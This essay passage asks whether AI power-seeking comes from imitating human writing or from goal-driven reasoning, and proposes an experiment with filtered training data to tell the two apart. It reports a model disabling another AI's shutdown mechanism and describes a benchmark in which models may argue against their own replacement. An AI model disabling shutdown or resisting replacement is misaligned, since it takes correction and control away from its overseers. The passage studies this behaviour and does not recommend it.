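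The hardest case for both explanations is a model that protects another AI. In experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI with which it had a history of friendly interactions. The computer scientist Dawn Song told Fortune that the prompts didn't stress the importance of completing a task or goal. Protecting the other AI wouldn't obviously help Gemini with its own work, so reasoning from the assigned goal is a poor explanation. Gemini could be imitating the loyalty that is common in human writing, but that would mean models copy more than rivalry from people.

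A behaviour can also come from both imitation and reasoning. Someone who learned to plan by reading books is still planning, and a language model may have learned means-end reasoning from the same text in which it encountered robot rebellions. Developers then train models to complete long tasks, which could strengthen that reasoning whatever its source. So even if a behaviour appears in the training text, the model may still be pursuing a goal.

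### The comparison that would settle it

*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model decides whether to replace one AI system with another. The model is the system in use in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. If it invents reasons against the upgrade in the first role and dismisses the same reasons in the second, it is favouring itself. Its judgement of the software can't explain the difference, because the facts of the case stay the same. But the model could still be playing a threatened machine in one version and an ambitious newcomer in the other.

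To separate imitation from reasoning, researchers would have to change the text a model learns from. They could train two models the same way, except that one model's text would leave out stories of rebellious machines, discussions of AI risk and as many accounts of human rivalry as possible. Both models would then need enough further training to be equally good at planning. Otherwise, one could appear safe only because it couldn't plan.

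Both models would face the same tasks, in versions where extra resources or staying switched on would help and versions where they wouldn't. Half of the versions would include a rival for the same reward, with no threat of removal. The other half would replace the rival with an impersonal obstacle equally likely to stop the model. Researchers would also need to vary the goals widely, because instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals, and most existing tests assign only a few.

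If the filtered model sought power whenever power was useful, with or without a rival, the behaviour would not require imitating those texts. If only the unfiltered model did so, the empirical form of the projection charge would be largely right. If both models sought more power only when they had a rival, competition would explain the behaviour that Bostrom and Omohundro attributed to having a goal. Filtering would be difficult because rivalry appears in nearly everything people write, from histories to football reports. Researchers could start by removing only the stories and discussions about AI, which are much easier to find.
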